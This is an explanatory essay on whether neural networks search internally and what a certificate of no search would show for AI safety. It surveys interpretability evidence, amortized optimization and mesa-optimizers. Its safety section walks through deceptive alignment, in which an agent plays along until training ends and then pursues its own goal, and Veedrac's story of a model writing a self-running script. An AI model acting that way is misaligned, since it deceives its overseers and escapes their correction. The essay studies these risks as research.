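# Neural networks that plan without search, and what a certificate of no search would show

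## Search, learned policies and what the certificate would claim

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs are good enough. Neural networks play board games, solve puzzles, control robots and write text. In many of these tasks, the value of an action depends on what happens several steps later. For example, a chess player may give up a knight to deliver checkmate two moves later. A system's planning ability is how well it chooses such actions, regardless of the mechanism it uses.

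A system that searches generates several candidate actions or plans, predicts their outcomes, scores them and picks one. A system can also apply responses it learned in training without comparing candidates. The difference matters in AI safety because some researchers regard a system that searches internally as an agent, with the dangers of one, and a system that doesn't as a tool. They would like a no-search certificate, which is a well-supported statement that a given network contains no search within a stated scope.

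A plan is a sequence of possible future actions. A policy is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does, so every system that acts has a policy, whether or not it searches. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In a language model, one forward pass produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

### One small problem, three programs

For example, an agent stands on one cell of a 5 by 5 grid, and its goal is another cell. Some cells are walls, and the agent moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right. The program's job is to give the first move of a shortest route.

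Breadth-first search finds the route at run time. It writes 1 on the open cells next to the start, 2 on the unmarked open cells next to those, and continues outwards until it reaches the goal. Then it follows the numbers back down to the start, which gives the route and its first move. Under the definition, the partial routes are the candidates, the cell each move leads to is the predicted outcome, and the number of steps is the score.

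A programmer could also run that algorithm once on every possible board, record the first move each time, and ship only the resulting table. There are 25 cells for the start and 24 left for the goal, which makes 600 pairs. Each of the other 23 cells is either open or a wall, which makes 2^23, or 8,388,608, layouts for each pair. The table therefore has 5,033,164,800 entries. At three bits per entry, enough for four directions and "no route", it takes up just under 2 gigabytes, but tables for larger grids soon become too big to store. At run time, this program looks up the board and reads off a move without comparing anything. It still makes the same move as breadth-first search on every board if both break ties in the same way.

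The shortest program has two rules: go toward the goal, and follow the wall when blocked. Each rule is a heuristic, a simple rule that ties a pattern in the input to a response. In a neural network, the heuristics are learned. On boards with few walls, these two usually give a correct first move, but they can fail on other boards. In one example, with rows numbered from the top and columns from the left, the agent is at row 3, column 2, and the goal is at row 3, column 5. There are walls at row 2, column 3; row 4, column 3; and row 3, column 4, so the cell to the agent's right is a pocket with only one way out. The agent steps into the pocket, steps back out, and repeats this forever because the program has no memory. Breadth-first search finds no new cells from the pocket and reaches the goal in seven moves through row 1 or row 5. A programmer can add rules for boards like this one, then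 more rules for the boards where those fail. A bag of heuristics is a collection of many heuristics whose combined votes give the answer, with no general algorithm behind them.

Look-ahead lies between heuristics and search. It means using information about future moves or states to choose the present action. A program that checks whether the straight line to the goal is free of walls, and uses the result to choose its move, looks ahead. It does not search, because it doesn't compare that line with any others. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) keep to this distinction in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They reported evidence of look-ahead in the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, using one forward pass per board. They list as a limitation that they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

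Having a plan is also different from having searched for it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They define a search algorithm much as above, as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. Inside the network they found what they call conclusive evidence of a plan that causes its actions, but very little evidence of search, although the network's behaviour suggested search to them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same type of network. They use the word "planning" for a system that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition requires more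 than a stored plan, but it does not explicitly require the system to compare several. So when a paper reports that a network "plans", it is worth checking which of these its authors tested for.

The table and breadth-first search also show why behaviour alone can't settle whether a system searches. They make the same moves on all 5 billion boards, but only one of them searches. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) likewise write that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. They define optimizers as systems that internally search a space of possibilities for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well because its designer optimized it to,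 but runs no optimization algorithm itself.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The grid programs illustrate a general distinction about when the work of finding a good action takes place. In direct optimization, the system computes the best response to each new situation when the situation arises:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_{a \in A} L(a, x)$$

Here x is the situation, A is the set of available actions, and L(a, x) is the loss, which measures how bad action a is in situation x. For breadth-first search on the grid, L is the length of the shortest route that begins with move a. The minimization has to be repeated for each new x.

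In amortized optimization, the minimization ranges over the parameters of a function, and it happens in training:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, a_i^*\big)$$

Here f is the network, θ is its weights, and the dataset consists of N inputs x_i with their known solutions a_i*. The term ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from the solution. Once training has found good weights, the network is an amortized policy, which acts by computing f(x) with those weights and does not have to minimize L for a particular x.

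*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives general versions of both formulas. To amortize optimization is to spread its computation over all the cases that the network will later handle. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network produces solutions to a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes about 8 seconds. Training doesn't require solved examples, because it can instead lower the average loss L of the network's own answers. Amos counts many of the policies produced by reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards, as amortized in this sense.

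The 5-billion-entry table is the extreme case of amortization, because every input is solved in advance. A network trained on a million of those boards would have to generalize to the rest, and might do so well or badly.

An amortized policy may still search when it runs, even though its weights were optimized in training. The second formula describes how the weights were produced, not what the network computes with them. Amos separates fully amortized models, which map the input to a solution without access to the objective, from semi-amortized models, which use the objective while they run, typically over several iterations. The designer of a semi-amortized model builds in the optimizer deliberately. Training might also produce a network that searches without being designed to, because searching was a good way to get the answers right. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer.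 A certificate of no search therefore requires more than knowing that a network was "just trained to imitate solutions".

### Why anyone wants a certificate, and what it would cover

The contrast between tools and agents behind much of this debate goes back to the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky. In the definitions that *Tools versus agents* quotes, a tool AI calculates which action would maximize some parameter and summarizes the calculation for a user, while an agent AI makes the same calculation and executes the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool, which *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reproduces, is Google Maps, which displays a route that the user can take or ignore, or change by adjusting some settings.

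On that definition, whether a system searches internally doesn't affect whether it is a tool. Route-finding software searches through routes and is still a tool, because it only displays the result. Other safety arguments depend on what happens inside the system. If the danger comes from a system searching for plans that serve an objective of its own, then a system with no internal search seems to lack the dangerous part. Hubinger and colleagues mention the possibility of getting safe and highly capable systems by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising. Anyone who relied on that would need a way to check whether it had worked, and a no-search certificate is the obvious candidate.

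Written out in full, a certificate would have roughly this form:

> When network N runs on inputs from the set X, no process within the computation C generates several candidate actions or plans, predicts their outcomes, scores them and picks one. The evidence is that method M found no such process and would have detected one, if present, with probability d.

N stands for one particular set of weights. Further training changes the weights, so a certificate for the old ones does not automatically apply to the new ones.

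The choice of X matters because a network may search on some inputs and rely on heuristics on others. For example, a grid program might follow the two rules until it is blocked and only then start a breadth-first search. It would never search on boards without walls, so an investigator who tested it only on those boards would certify it. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where look-ahead was likely, so they started with 900,000 chess puzzles, discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, and kept about 22,500. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and a study of routine positions might well have found no look-ahead.

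C fixes how much of the system the statement covers. In normal play, Leela's network sits inside an engine that runs Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that explores many lines of play and uses the network to guide the exploration. The engine would still search by design even if a certificate for a single forward pass of the network were correct. The gap between one pass and the whole system is wider with language models. The model's output becomes part of its next input, so over many passes it can write down several options, compare them and choose one, although each pass only produces the next token. A certificate for one forward pass is a far smaller claim than a certificate for everything a deployed system does, and people who cite one should be clear about which they have.

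### The strength of a null result

The certificate is a claim that search is absent, so its strength depends on d, the probability above that the method detects search when it is present. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a network searches and uses a method with no false positives. If the method detects real search 90% of the time, a null result lowers the probability of search from 50% to about 9%. If it detects real search 30% of the time, a null result lowers the probability only to about 41%.

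The methods come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Most of them work on activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output.

- Probing trains a small model to predict some chosen quantity, such as a future move, from the network's activations.
- Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measures how the network's output changes.
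- Activation patching replaces a component's activations on one input with its activations from a run on another input, and again measures the change in output.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes probing, which shows what information is present in a network, from causal methods such as patching, which are needed to show what information the network uses. A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that decoding a future word from a language model's activations is not sufficient evidence that the model plans. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this kind of error a "rung mismatch", in which a causal claim rests on evidence that is only correlational.

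The more serious problem with using probes to show absence is that the investigator has to guess beforehand what to look for. Bush and colleagues guessed that their Sokoban network would represent, for each square of the board, the direction in which a box would next leave it, and that a linear probe could read this. They were right, but if the probes had failed, that would have shown only that the network did not encode that quantity in that way. Taufeeque and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for several plans represented at the same time, and for anything that might decide between them, and found neither. They did not conclude that the network does no search, and they also could not rule out that it runs on heuristics spread over several steps.

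Ablation and patching can also miss search when investigators apply them to one component at a time, as they commonly do. Suppose a network represents two routes and picks the shorter. Ablating the longer route changes nothing, since the network was not going to take it, but ablating the shorter one makes the correct move less likely. An investigator who records only the probability of the correct move will see that one route matters and the other does not. Look-ahead along a single line would produce the same result, so the investigator cannot detect the comparison between routes that makes this search.

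Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how large such blind spots can be. They take an idealized case in which each component's output depends linearly on the previous component's output, and consider every explanation that a cubic polynomial in those outputs can express. Patching one component at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of this space of explanations when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. In real language models they found no exact blindness, but in 171 of 185 runs the interaction they had predicted was more than ten times as visible when they patched both components together. The blind spot can be harmless. In one well-known circuit of the small language model GPT-2, changing an earlier component altered the effect of a later one by only 2.62% in the median run, but an investigator has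 to do the joint experiment to find that out.

One way to estimate d would be to try the method on networks that are known to search. Hubinger and colleagues describe one, TreeQN, whose designers built a tree search into its computation. A method that missed this search could not support a certificate. Finding it would be encouraging, but search that arises in training may look quite different from search that an engineer designed. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* warns against expecting a distinct "optimization module" separate from the rest of the network. A method that looks for such a module could score well on TreeQN and still miss a more diffuse process.

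Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, examines whether language models' explanations of their answers draw on the computation that produced the answers, and proposes a rule for null results that also applies here. A failed test supports only the verdict "not established" for the pathway tested, because the influence may run through a nonlinear encoding or through components outside the test. Positive results need controls too. In one of Eftekharizadeh's experiments, a direction in the activations predicted a planted hint very accurately and had a large effect on the output, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. An investigator with uncontrolled tests could therefore report search in a network that has none. A certificate of no search would rest on null results, so the first rule matters more for it. A handful of failed tests would justify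 "search not established", but "no search" would also require an argument that the tests covered the ways in which this network could have searched.

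## The view that absence of search is a safety property

A certificate of no search is worth having only if a network without search is safer than one with it. The usual argument that it is safer starts with the mesa-optimizer, a network that learned to search during training. Hubinger and colleagues see two dangers in such a network. The programmers may unintentionally build a powerful optimization process, and that process may optimize for something other than the objective they trained it on.

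### Competent pursuit of the wrong objective

A training procedure scores a network by a base objective, such as a reward. A network that searches also scores its own candidate plans, using a criterion called its mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective. Training scores only the network's outputs, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same outputs on the training data get the same score.

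Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In these mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may reliably go to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment, and describe it as a case where the agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not.

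An agent with the heuristic "move toward red" would make the same mistake about color without search. Search makes the agent better at acting on it. The two-rule grid program fails on some boards that breadth-first search solves. Likewise, a searching agent with the wrong objective would reach the red objects even in mazes unlike any it saw in training, where an agent using heuristics would get stuck more often.

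The most worrying case in the paper is an agent that knows about its own training. In the toy example, the agent moves on a 3 by 3 grid for five episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B straight away, training corrects it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and to B in the rest, it reaches B three times. An agent that ranks these plans by its mesa-objective will therefore behave well until training ends, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. For this to happen, the agent needs an objective that extends across weight updates, a model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

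Training does not reward the switch to B, because training is over by then. The switch results from comparing plans. A network that does not compare plans would have to learn the switch some other way, such as from examples of similar behavior in its data. This is probably the best reason to think that absence of search would help.

Hubinger and colleagues do not themselves claim that a network without search is safe. In a footnote, they write that their underlying worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that optimization is notoriously hard to define and that the paper defines it "in a very mechanistic way".

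### When training would favor search

The paper also has a small model of when to expect mesa-optimizers. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of optimization of its own in each situation, and the rest goes into tuning the network's responses directly. If there are N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy, the tuning has to spread over all N, while the network's own search applies in full to whichever situation it is in. Training then favors the x that gives the most optimization per situation:

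$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². If there is only one kind of situation, the best x is half a bit, and nearly all of the optimization goes into tuned responses. If there are 1,000 kinds, tuning alone provides one bit per situation, while search alone provides about 32.

Hubinger and colleagues say this toy model makes many questionable assumptions, but it suggests that varied tasks favor search and narrow tasks favor heuristics. They also expect a preference for short programs to favor search, because a general maze-solving algorithm has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long maze. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect. So a developer who wanted a network without search could restrict its tasks or penalize slow computation. But if a mesa-optimizer appeared anyway, the time penalty could favor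 a crude proxy for the base objective, because a proxy is often quicker to compute than the objective itself. The only model they say will never be a mesa-optimizer is a table that learns the answer to each input independently.

### Why an amortized policy might stay close to its data

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes a more general safety argument about what each kind of system does with more compute and how far its behavior can move from what people have already seen.

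Compute and time are the main limits on a direct optimizer such as a tree search, because the tree of possible actions grows exponentially with depth. At 30 moves per position, looking four moves ahead means 810,000 lines of play, and looking six ahead means 729 million. A program with enough compute to look two moves further may find a line that overturns its earlier choice, and this need not have been predictable from its previous games. Millidge argues that, with enough compute, such a system can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior.

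An amortized policy has no search tree to extend, so its ability in a new situation depends on how well its network generalizes from the training data. Millidge thinks that current networks almost certainly can't generalize accurately to situations arbitrarily far from that data, and suspects that this is a general limit on function approximation, the fitting of a flexible function to examples. An amortized policy also needs far more data than a search does. An amortized chess player would have to see millions of games, whereas a program that runs a tree search needs only the rules and a great deal of compute.

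On this view, with unlimited compute, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized policy would converge on the Bayes-optimal posterior. That posterior is the best estimate of which solutions go with which inputs, given the training data. More compute therefore makes the policy a more accurate model of the data, which should make it safer if the data makes dangerous behavior very improbable. The main remaining risk is misgeneralization, where the network gives dangerous behavior more probability than the data supports.

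Millidge illustrates this with the example of asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. The training text contains no such book, but it does contain speculation about what a solution might look like, so a model that predicts the text better will imitate that speculation better. The model could produce a real solution only by misgeneralizing, which should become rarer as the model improves. Millidge allows that a model may at some stage be capable enough to work out a solution but not yet accurate enough to leave it out. The example applies to models trained only to predict text, and it shows that the limit that makes such a model safer also makes it less useful.

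Finally, Millidge expects amortized policies to follow the power laws measured in current generative models. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same fraction, for example by 11% if the exponent is 0.05. Returns diminish sharply, and researchers can extrapolate the curve before they train the next model. Millidge infers that people could characterize an amortized policy's behavior in unfamiliar situations before they deploy it, and that this behavior would probably stay near what the policy did before. Millidge also infers that sudden jumps in ability from very little data are much less likely. Developers could also choose an amortized policy's training data, whereas with a direct optimizer of unbounded power, everything depends on the reward function.

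The contrast is sharpest in chess, where a search program has the exact rules. In most other settings, a searcher has to predict outcomes with a learned model, which has its own limits. Millidge argues in the discussion under the post that small errors in prediction or action compound, so long plans quickly become very uncertain, and practical systems replan at every step. This casts doubt on the idea that a searcher's ability grows without limit as it gets more compute. It is weaker evidence that a searcher's behavior would stay predictable, because a deep search through a faulty model can settle on a strange plan that the model wrongly predicts will turn out well.

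### The proviso about hidden and distributed search

The argument covers fully amortized policies, but Millidge warns that training may produce a direct optimizer inside a policy that looks amortized. People would then overestimate the system's safety and underestimate how well it generalizes.

Millidge considers whether search could form within a single forward pass or across several. Within a pass, the main obstacle is the architecture, because the pass has a fixed length, with no recurrence and no support for the branching that tree search needs. Even so, language models can learn to solve linear regression problems within a pass, which may mean that they run an iterative algorithm there. One commenter thought Millidge was still too confident that the architecture would hinder search, because nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires and the space of feed-forward networks is very large.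 Search could also form across passes if a language model's output tokens carried hidden information from one pass to the next, and a scratchpad or external memory would make this much easier. Millidge already counted chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, as a very basic form of direct optimization.

The proviso has since become more important. In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Millidge (2025) still describes purely amortized pretrained models as an easy case for alignment. But by then the field was moving to online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own fresh outputs, and so to agents that combine direct and amortized optimization. Millidge expects new dangers from this change, and more from agents that keep learning after deployment. So, by its author's own account,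 the most developed argument for the safety of amortized policies does not cover the agents that developers have since begun to build.

### A goal that can be replaced

Search raises a further concern because a search algorithm often keeps its objective separate from the procedure for meeting it. A programmer can make the breadth-first program head for the most distant cell it can reach by changing a line or two, so that it numbers the cells as before and then picks the highest number. Making the same change to the table requires recomputing all 5 billion entries. A large bag of learned heuristics is also hard to redirect, because its goal is spread across the rules.

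If a network contains a general search procedure with a replaceable objective, further training or an attacker with access to the weights might change the objective and leave the planning ability intact. Someone who wants systems without search can cite this risk as a reason to prefer heuristics.

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, sees the same fact as an opportunity. With good enough interpretability tools, people could find the network's search process and its internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and point the search at that concept. They would no longer have to hope that training had produced the right mesa-objective, though they would still have to choose a good target. The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target and a search process that can be redirected. Wentworth suggests,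 without arguing for it, that if either assumption fails, the system might not be very dangerous, for instance because dangerous intelligence turns out to require retargetable search.

Some commenters doubted that a capable search would be so easy to redirect. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't rank 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, so most of its ability would come from the heuristics that proposed them, and those heuristics may suit only one goal. One commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which speeds up its search with specialized judgments about which moves are likely to win. If its goal were changed to concern only the number of its pawns, those judgments and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line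 distance, which ignores the walls, can guide a search between any two points.

Both sides could be right about different systems. Stockfish's search would still work with a pawn-counting goal, but its evaluation of positions would not carry over, so the redirected program would be a much weaker player. Retargetability is a matter of degree, and a network can contain search yet be hard to point at a new goal. This weakens both Wentworth's hope and the corresponding fear.

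### Objections to Millidge's argument

One commenter objected that anything can be described as modeling a distribution, so the description doesn't make a system any more benign. The commenter also argued that moving the problem to the data doesn't solve it, because developers have no dataset that shows how a superintelligent system should behave. Another commenter answered that the claim has content because Millidge uses it to rule out the textbook from 2100. That is a fair answer to the charge that the claim is empty, but whether the distribution is safe still depends on what is in it. A policy trained on a searcher's moves, for instance, may inherit some of the searcher's dangers.

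Language models learn largely from data produced by people pursuing goals, and they imitate such people well. One commenter took this as a sign that something close to search happens within the forward pass. Another replied that training on such a scale could produce heuristics that add up to goal-directed behavior without search. The reply is plausible, but it weakens the safety argument, because if heuristics can add up to goal-directed behavior, knowing that a network doesn't search is less useful for predicting what it will do.

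Another objection is that the comparison at unlimited compute holds the training data fixed. In reinforcement learning, developers use much of any extra compute to give the agent more experience. With unlimited compute, the data would cover everything the agent's exploration can reach, including the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would have found, and the policy would learn to produce them. The commenter who raised this objection asked whether pruning such a dataset would be easier than pruning a search.

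A partial reply is that the data exists before deployment, so developers can filter it, change the reward or restrict exploration, while a searcher may first come up with an unwanted plan when it acts. However, developers can filter out only what they recognize as unwanted, and the advantage disappears if the system keeps learning after deployment.

The objection about scaling laws is the strongest. These laws relate compute and data to a network's loss on inputs like those it trained on, but the safety argument depends on predictions about unfamiliar inputs. A commenter who shared Millidge's intuition expected misgeneralization to decrease with scale, but doubted that anyone could say by how much, since nobody can quantify all the unfamiliar situations a system might encounter. For example, the red-door agent's loss on mazes with red doors could fall along a perfect power law, but the curve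 would not show what the agent does when the doors are blue.

Some evidence suggests that direct and amortized optimization behave differently in practice. In rejection sampling, which is direct, a program generates many answers, scores them with a learned model of human preferences and keeps the best. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is amortized, developers train the language model on such scores so that it gives a good answer at the first attempt. Under either method, the score can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. A commenter pointed to research in which this over-optimization followed a different mathematical form for each method. This supports the distinction, but the commenter claimed the difference only for familiar inputs, and a different form does not by itself make the amortized method safer.

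A defender of the view could still make the weaker claim that an amortized policy in an unfamiliar situation will more often fail through incompetence than by competently pursuing the wrong thing. This is true of the two-rule grid program, but it is less reassuring for policies whose heuristics cover more situations, because fewer situations are unfamiliar enough to make them incompetent.

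## The view that ability matters and mechanism does not

On the opposing view, the absence of search does not make an AI system safer, because the system affects the world only through its outputs, such as text, moves, purchases and motor commands. If two systems give the same outputs on every input they will meet, they do the same harm, even if only one of them searches.

This is because the two systems, if placed in identical copies of one situation, would receive the same first input and give the same output. Both copies would then change in the same way, so the next input would also be the same. This would repeat at every step, so the two histories would match throughout, including any accidents. If chance plays a part, the probabilities would match instead. The 5-billion-entry table and the breadth-first program are such a pair. A pedestrian would be in the same danger whichever one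 steered a forklift along a route that crossed a footpath.

"Outputs" has to include everything that reaches the outside world, such as how long the system takes to answer. A commenter under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post about telling tables from other programs, wrote that for most practical purposes a program that calculates a function is just a very good compression of the function's table. The commenter made exceptions for side effects like heat and for any conscious experience people might attribute to the program. The argument also holds only if nobody modifies either system, because the breadth-first program is easier to redirect than the table.

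### Block's look-up machine

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) considered the extreme case of equal outputs in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view refines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing. A large team of programmers records every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each further reply from the judge, it picks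 again from the conversations that match everything typed so far. Block calls this searching a list, but the machine only retrieves a matching record, without predicting where a reply will lead or scoring one reply against another.

The machine responds sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produced it. He makes the same point with another example, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. Jones's brilliant games are not evidence that Jones is brilliant.

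Someone could accept all of this and still say that mechanism is irrelevant to safety. Jones deserves no credit for the moves, but each grandmaster is as likely to lose as if Jones had thought of them. Block also extends the machine to a robot that has a finite range of possible sensory inputs and acts as intelligently as a person in every situation. Such a robot could burgle a house or talk someone out of their savings as well as a person could. And if one of the recorded conversations contains working instructions for making a poison, they will work for whoever receives them. Block asks who deserves credit for the replies, which depends on where they came from, but the harm depends on what happens after the machine gives them.

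### The objection that the table could not exist

Nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is about the concept of intelligence. That reply does not work in a debate about safety, which concerns systems that people can build.

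However, anyone who objects that the table is harmless because it can't exist has accepted that it would be dangerous if it did. If systems without search are safe only because they could never be big enough to be very capable, then they are safe because of their limited ability, which is the ability view.

The objection also weakens the ability view. A real system that matches the table on a huge number of inputs has to be far smaller than the table, which limits the mechanisms it could use. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this into a test. A program that gives more correct answers than a table of the same length could store is not a table. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, applies the same idea to agents. Any policy that performs well could have a table version, but a cap on description length excludes the tables, and the shorter policy gets its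 structure from the compression. Altair suspects that short policies with robustly good performance must have the structure of an agent, but has not proved it. So the size argument rules out tables, but the policy that remains might search or might rely on many heuristics.

### Dangerous answers from a system that only answers

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, replaces the impossible table with a much more realistic system, a language model that has better intuition than any human but no wants, memory or plans. One forward pass is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. The network consists of specific tricks and memorized facts, with no general reasoning algorithm.

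A user asks the model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model outputs a short script for the user's computer to run. The script asks the model for ideas, asks it to write code for each idea, and runs the code. The model can give this answer just by being good at answering questions, without wanting paperclips or having a hidden plan, because a script that tries many ideas at once is a good answer.

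In the story, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed or placed many orders. Or one call to the model might have suggested improvements to the script, such as telling later calls how much time was left. Some of the resulting programs would coordinate better than others, and one of them might shut the rest down. The process of generating plans and selecting among them would then run outside the model, so a no-search certificate for a single forward pass would still be correct.

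Veedrac argues that restrictions on the model's answers would not remove the problem. If the user rules out answers that call the same model, it outputs one that calls a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice helps to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, and a short string of bits sent to the wrong machine could then kill everyone. If the user allows only existing technology, the model's answers improve computers so much that someone else builds a dangerous AI. In Veedrac's view, the danger comes from extreme ability at general tasks, which brings dangerous things, including agents, within reach. Search appears in the account only during training and as a consequence of the model's outputs.

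The central point holds: a plan that arrives as text is as dangerous as its contents, however the system produced the text.

 

The rest of the argument is less secure. It needs a model whose answers are far better than the text it learned from, but Millidge argues that a more accurate predictor would give such answers less often. The model also has to foresee roughly what the script would do. Veedrac grants that this involves some core of choosing by consequences, so the model at least looks ahead. A commenter under the post found the whole argument too abstract and thought it clearly false that agency and optimization power are independent. The story also applies only to questions that allow many kinds of answer, unlike a request to measure an electron's mass, where even an excellent answer is only a number.

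Finally, somebody has to run the script. Veedrac accepts that refusing to run it is easier when no agent is trying to get it run. A model without search may therefore be safer when its users are careful, but careless users would lose most of that benefit.

### Competence at many goals implies a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices encode a model of its environment, whatever its architecture and training. This undermines one possible defense of certificates, that a system without search at least lacks the knowledge of cause and effect that planning requires.

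*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term for an approximation of the transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The transition function can be used to simulate the environment.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state. It is a deterministic policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest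 sequence. For every goal ψ up to depth n, the agent has to satisfy a regret bound, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

$$P(\psi \mid \pi, s_0) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi', s_0)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent's policy π achieves ψ from the starting state. The maximum is the highest probability any policy could reach, and δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.1, the agent's probability of achieving each goal is at least 90% of that maximum.

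The proof recovers the transition function from the agent's choices between two alternatives. Suppose a robot stands on a slippery floor, and an investigator wants to know the probability p that a step forward from that spot succeeds. The investigator gives the robot this goal: either turn left now and then attempt the step ten times, with at most r successes, or turn right now and then attempt it ten times, with more than r successes. The robot can return to the spot between attempts but can't change the odds of the step, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. Its first turn shows the investigator which one that is.

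Suppose p is 0.7. The probability of at most 6 successes in ten attempts is about 35%, and of at most 7 about 62%, so an optimal robot turns right for every r up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The investigator sees the switch at 7 and estimates p as 7/10. If the failure rate can be as high as 50%, the robot may choose the less likely alternative at 6 or 7, so the switch can come anywhere from 6 to 8 and the estimate is less precise.

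Repeating this for each state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. Writing P for the true probability of a transition and P̂ for the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.011 for goals of depth 5,001. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode an accurate model if the bound holds for deep enough goals. The model may still be inaccurate for rare transitions, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the transition's probability.

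Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents broke the theorem's main assumption because they failed completely on some goals at every depth. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that handle only immediate goals. To reach a given state on the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which replaces the worst-case regret bound with an average one, has the same exemption. The theorem also does not apply to a policy trained for a single purpose, such as winning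 at chess, because it requires an agent that accepts many goals.

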